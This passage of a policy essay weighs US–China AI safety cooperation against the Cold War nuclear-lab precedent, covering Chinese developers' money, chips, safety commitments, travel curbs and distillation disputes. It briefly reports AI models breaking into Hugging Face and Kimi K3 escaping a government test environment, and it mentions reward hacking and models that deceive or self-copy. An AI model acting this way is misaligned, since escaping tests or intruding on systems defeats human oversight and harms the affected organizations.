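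These tools might show how much computing a company used or which model it tested, but they cannot show that the model is safe. The tests are not yet good enough to rule out a particular dangerous ability, so a result may be wrong even if the company reports it honestly.

Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. The 2025 Singapore Consensus mentions that built-in mechanisms could block or halt unauthorized work as well as report it. A Chinese company that used American chips could reasonably fear a hidden kill switch, as Pakistan did with American locks. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. The two sides could also build the tools jointly, as American and Soviet specialists did with the devices that protected bomb secrets during yield measurements.

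The AI equivalents are at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering. Bucknall and colleagues suggest additional safeguards, such as spot checks on chip shipments. An inspector inside a data center might also learn security details that the owner wants to keep secret. Records from declared chips provide no information about data centers that a government has not declared. CORRTEX, the American method of measuring nuclear yields with a cable, had the same limitation with secret tests.

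Open-weight models make part of this easier because inspectors can examine the weights like anyone else, but only after release. Developers first use their most capable models internally, including to help build the next ones, and outsiders see little of this. The 2026 report calls this lack of outside awareness a potential barrier to international agreements. A rule that applied only to released models would not cover the period of internal use, when the gap between what a developer and other governments know about a new system is largest.

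## What Chinese AI developers want, fear and may do

Any exchange of safety methods or test results would need the consent of the people who hold them, and in China most of those people work for companies. After 1991, the Russian weapons institutes had run out of money, and Moscow let them deal with Americans partly because it could not pay them itself. Chinese developers in 2026, by contrast, have plenty of money, and Beijing is making it harder for their staff to go abroad.

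### Money

In June 2026 DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that they invested more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, on terms that heavily favored the company. They had to invest through a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They received no votes and cannot sell for five years. The only exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its votes. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan himself.

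By October DeepSeek had raised about 100 billion yuan in another funding round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. That is roughly 17 times the total donors had given the Moscow science center for former weapons scientists by 2010. No Western foundation could offer DeepSeek a grant large enough to influence it.

The other leading companies are similarly rich. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, closed a private round at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Its annual recurring revenue, a measure of expected yearly sales, had risen from $300 million in June to about $1 billion. Alibaba is one of its investors. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had a stock market value of $66 billion in September, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files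 for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

Several of these figures come from unnamed people close to the deals, and valuations can fall quickly. The Chinese companies are also much poorer than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each raised more than $100 billion. But they are short of money for data centers, and a safety grant would not fix that.

### Chips, customers and methods

Chinese AI developers want chips most. Writers for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, talked to AI researchers in China, and nearly all of them said their companies lacked computing power. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the scarcity as something Chinese developers have learned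 to manage. It also notes that they need chips for safety evaluation, so a company short of chips may have to choose between testing a model and serving customers.

The state does not always want what the companies want. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Washington had licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to some Chinese firms, but none had reportedly reached China because the Communist Party restricted purchases. A company may therefore badly want a chip that its own government would rather it did without, though Western scientists can't supply chips anyway.

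They may have more to offer on reputation, because Chinese developers now sell abroad. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service, and the chief executive of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, says it has nearly halved its AI spending by using cheaper models, including Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM (Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*). Moonshot has hired Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America for its planned Hong Kong share sale. Such a company has a commercial reason to care whether foreigners think its models are safe, whereas a Russian warhead designer in 1992 had no foreign customers.

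The Chinese government also wants standing. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats such institutions as part of China's bid to set the rules for AI, helped by cheap and powerful open-weight models. A government with that ambition would find it awkward for its companies to appear as pupils at a Western workshop.

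There is less evidence that developers want foreign safety methods. They are working on safety themselves. The October 2026 issues of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from earning high scores without doing the intended task. But the public requests for technical exchange have come mostly from policy scholars such as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University.

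### What they say they fear

For years, most of the public discussion of severe AI risks in China came from professors. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements from both countries. Its Chinese sources included Peking University scientists who expected a catastrophe if AI began improving itself explosively, and a national standards committee that told companies to be careful with models able to deceive people or copy themselves. The paper quoted Anthropic's chief executive, but no head of a Chinese company that trained frontier models.

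Company leaders have since become more willing to speak. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) reports that Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both discussed artificial general intelligence in public and emphasized safety evaluation and responsible deployment. In November 2026 Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who previously worked at OpenAI, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability, and soon their ability in biology, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

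Yao was describing misuse, which Chinese institutions have tended to rank above loss of control, in which a system escapes human direction. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes a report in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. The ranking may be changing, since Concordia reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a danger. The two sides already share fears of hacking and biological weapons, a greater overlap than the Americans and the Chinese weapons academy had in the 1990s.

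### Promises and practice

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test for severe threats, be open about what their most advanced models could and could not do, and set up teams responsible for security. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that these commitments closely followed those made by developers from several countries at a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024, and hoped the resemblance would help industry practice converge.

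Safety commitments are easy to make, and Chinese AI companies' early record of keeping them was poor. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic commitments. It also called compliance patchy worldwide. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, thirteen Chinese companies later signed separate commitments on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

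In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework, written with Concordia, for how developers should monitor and manage severe risks. The two organizations released results from their own tests at the same time. The laboratory's work shows that a Chinese institution can do this to an international standard. But the laboratory is state-backed and does not depend on selling models for its income, so its example is little evidence of whether a company racing to release a model will do the same.

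American companies are an imperfect standard for judging Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades developers' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index names five companies, none of them Chinese, that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But the institute also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

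Outsiders have also tested the models. CAICT found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards. The first 2026 report from Concordia's monitoring platform found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, the platform's measures of risk had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. These headline findings are not specific to Chinese models. Concordia is also in an unusual position because it helped write the Shanghai framework and now judges the field, but it has still published unflattering results.

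### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that the defenders used a Chinese open-weight model. Xiao identifies its maker as Z.ai and treats the episode as evidence that the two countries need each other when something goes wrong. That overstates the case a little, because anyone could download the model and nobody in China had to do anything.

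Chinese readers learned a good deal about the incident from American disclosures. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes a long 29 August account in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, which drew heavily on the published investigations and Western news reports.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute but did not go on to attack other companies' websites. In October the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Bloomberg's Luz Ding and Mark Anderson, reports both cases and describes how four developers had changed their releases by mid-November.

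| Developer | Model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August | Reviewed the model's security and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen model | Kept the weights private |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Removed hacking material from the training data |
| Tencent | Hy4, November | Reduced the model's hacking functions |

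Moonshot gave the most detail. It said it did not want to publish weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version trained without precautions to limit hacking ability scored 90.5 percent. K3.1 Pro still did better than the model it replaced, so Moonshot slowed the growth of that ability but did not reverse it. Nobody had independently verified the figures when Moonshot announced them.

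It is hard to tell how much of this was fear and how much was obedience. In October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Moonshot announced its precautions about a week later, but it must have decided on them earlier, because a developer has to remove material from the training data before training the model. But officials had already given hints. Reuters revealed in July that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, says the options went as far as barring public release. Alibaba also has a business reason to keep its weights private, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay for access.

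Developers have therefore become more cautious about what they release, but there is less sign that they want to slow down. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to pace development a "self-serving bid for profit".

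### Who may travel and who may speak

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad. China had long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. Officials decide whom to cover by how important they judge a person to be, regardless of rank or employer, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* in The Straits Times. Some engineers previously had to report their travel plans but did not need approval. In 2025 the authorities had advised leading founders and researchers to avoid the United States.

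The limits have since tightened. On 15 September 2026 China adopted rules that let the authorities refuse exit to anyone they consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Two weeks later the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying another Bloomberg report, said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. The Soviet authorities understood well that travelers are less likely to defect if a relative stays behind.

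The travel reports rest on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse permission to travel. Beijing seems mainly worried about losing technology and talent. While it investigated Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, it barred two Manus founders from leaving China. It later told Meta to undo the deal. A safety meeting may be harmless by comparison, but the official who approves an engineer's trip has to take responsibility for what the engineer says there.

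Little is publicly known about how Chinese officials choose who attends a particular meeting. The approval requirement gives them a veto over company staff who want to travel, and in official talks they choose the delegation. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, as saying that China used the talks under President Biden mainly "to gather information about the United States". Hart was on the American side, and American officials presumably also hoped to learn about China.

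No single body speaks for China on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight Chinese institutions with a stake in the subject, from the internet regulator to the armed forces, and nine American ones, none of which is clearly in charge of it. Scientists have their own organization, the China AI Safety & Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as their counterpart to other countries' government safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Foreign researchers can approach the association without going through the foreign ministry, but it is unclear whether it can arrange for a DeepSeek engineer to travel abroad.

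The state is also bringing the companies under closer control. Moonshot had to move its legal home from abroad to mainland China before it could sell shares. By September the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion that they had passed users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's model. The investigation will make both companies careful about sending staff to American developers.

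Schaefer expects China to become less open and withhold details if it has a serious AI incident, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a guess from one precedent in another field, but it should worry anyone relying on informal contacts to explain an emergency.

Meetings by video or in third countries would reduce some of these obstacles, and Xiao recommends both. She also asks both governments to make sure researchers can take part without fearing trouble over later travel or damage to their employers.

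### American suspicion

American developers shut out Chinese customers before Beijing began restricting travel. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked developers in mainland China from connecting their software to its models, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies abroad.

The main American complaint is about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Many companies distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model saves a lot of research but usually breaks the competitor's terms of use. After the Kimi K3 launch in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to covertly distill American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a US register of organizations that need a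 license to receive American technology, would be "on the table" (Lawfare). OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says American AI companies want Washington to regulate the practice.

Kratsios made his accusation on X, which is poorly suited to setting out technical evidence. The Chinese investigation suggests that the companies did have some exchange with Claude, but a company might forward a query to Claude just to give its customer a better answer. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, and Schaefer reports a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation would itself be an unfair trading practice.

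The Chinese side is also suspicious of American AI. A Chinese government database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao describes these moves as a cycle of retaliation that could wreck the official dialogue.

American sanctions have affected scientific bodies before. In May 2019 the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes journals and runs conferences, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers after the US put Huawei on the Entity List. Chinese researchers protested, and the IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified the rules. Organizers of safety workshops, most of whom have fewer lawyers than the IEEE, would face the same legal question if Bessent carried out his threat against Moonshot.

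### Selling against each other

A joint US–UK evaluation found that Kimi K3 roughly matched American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to the Lawfare writers who had visited Chinese researchers. This fits the 2026 Singapore Consensus's estimate for open-weight models in general. Some rankings make the gap look smaller. Chatham House noted in August that K3 was third on the Vals Index, a comparison of language models, behind two versions of Claude.

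A six-month gap is short enough for American companies to fear that any useful hint will help a competitor catch up, and long enough for Chinese companies to suspect that an agreement to slow down would leave them permanently behind. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing for ChinaTalk, compares this with China's nuclear policy. He thinks Beijing is building up to parity with the United States and will not negotiate limits while it is behind (Kimmel).

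AI companies compete for customers, which the weapons laboratories did not. Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 each worked only for its own government, and neither lost business when the other designed a better warhead. When they measured a superconductor together, both gained a result they could publish. An AI company's know-how is what it sells, and an engineer who explains why a training run failed may save a competitor months of work.

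AI companies also decide for themselves what is secret, and may change their minds with every new model, whereas weapons scientists worked under their government's classification rules. Company staff change employers too. Yao took what he knew from OpenAI to Tencent, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked at Meta and Google. Such moves have carried tacit knowledge between the US and China for years, and safety workshops are unlikely to transfer as much.

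Chinese developers compete just as hard with each other. When DeepSeek released its cheap V4.1 Flash model in September, shares in Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, fell. People in the industry talk of a "DeepSeek death zone", where a company can hardly survive unless its models are better or cheaper than DeepSeek's. A company that delays a release for extra testing may therefore lose customers at home before it loses any to OpenAI. A rule that binds all the companies could solve that problem, and the Chinese government is much better placed to impose one than foreign scientists, who can't solve it by explaining a test more clearly.

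Competition can also give Chinese and American AI companies a commercial reason to contact each other, which weapons laboratories did not have. Moonshot has been talking to Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them host Kimi in return for a share of the revenue. If they agree, American engineers will run a leading Chinese model on their own machines and will want to know about its faults.

### Has the analogy failed?

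The Russian precedent may still be useful, but Chinese AI developers are in a different position. American money gave Americans access to Russia's closed cities because the people there needed it, and cooperation faded as Russia recovered. Chinese developers don't have that need. They also compete for customers with the people they would be talking to, their government controls their travel, and Washington refuses to sell them what they want most.

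People who have negotiated with China tend to share this pessimism. Kimmel asked seven former US officials to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. They gave only nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. Six people involved in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful on almost every topic. The samples are tiny and come largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the difference between the groups is believable because the officials had watched more agreements fail.

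On the other hand, dependence did lasting harm to the Russian program, because Moscow came to resent the liability terms it had accepted when it was poor. A Chinese company that funds its own work can refuse terms it dislikes at the start, which is better than accepting them and withdrawing twenty years later. Its researchers can also openly disagree with American colleagues without risking their salaries. The reciprocity that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University demands is more realistic with such a company than it was with Arzamas-16.

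Equality between the partners is not enough by itself to make a joint program grow. The Chinese weapons academy also paid its own costs in the 1990s, but its program with the Americans stayed small, partly because the two sides wanted different things from it.

A solvent partner is therefore most useful where it has a result the other side lacks. Moonshot may have one in K3.1 Pro, a large commercial trial of filtering the training data, which the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes as the hardest safeguard to remove. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let anyone test the filtered model and try to restore its hacking skills. But only Moonshot has the unfiltered version for comparison, so a Western laboratory would need its help to find out what the filtering achieved.
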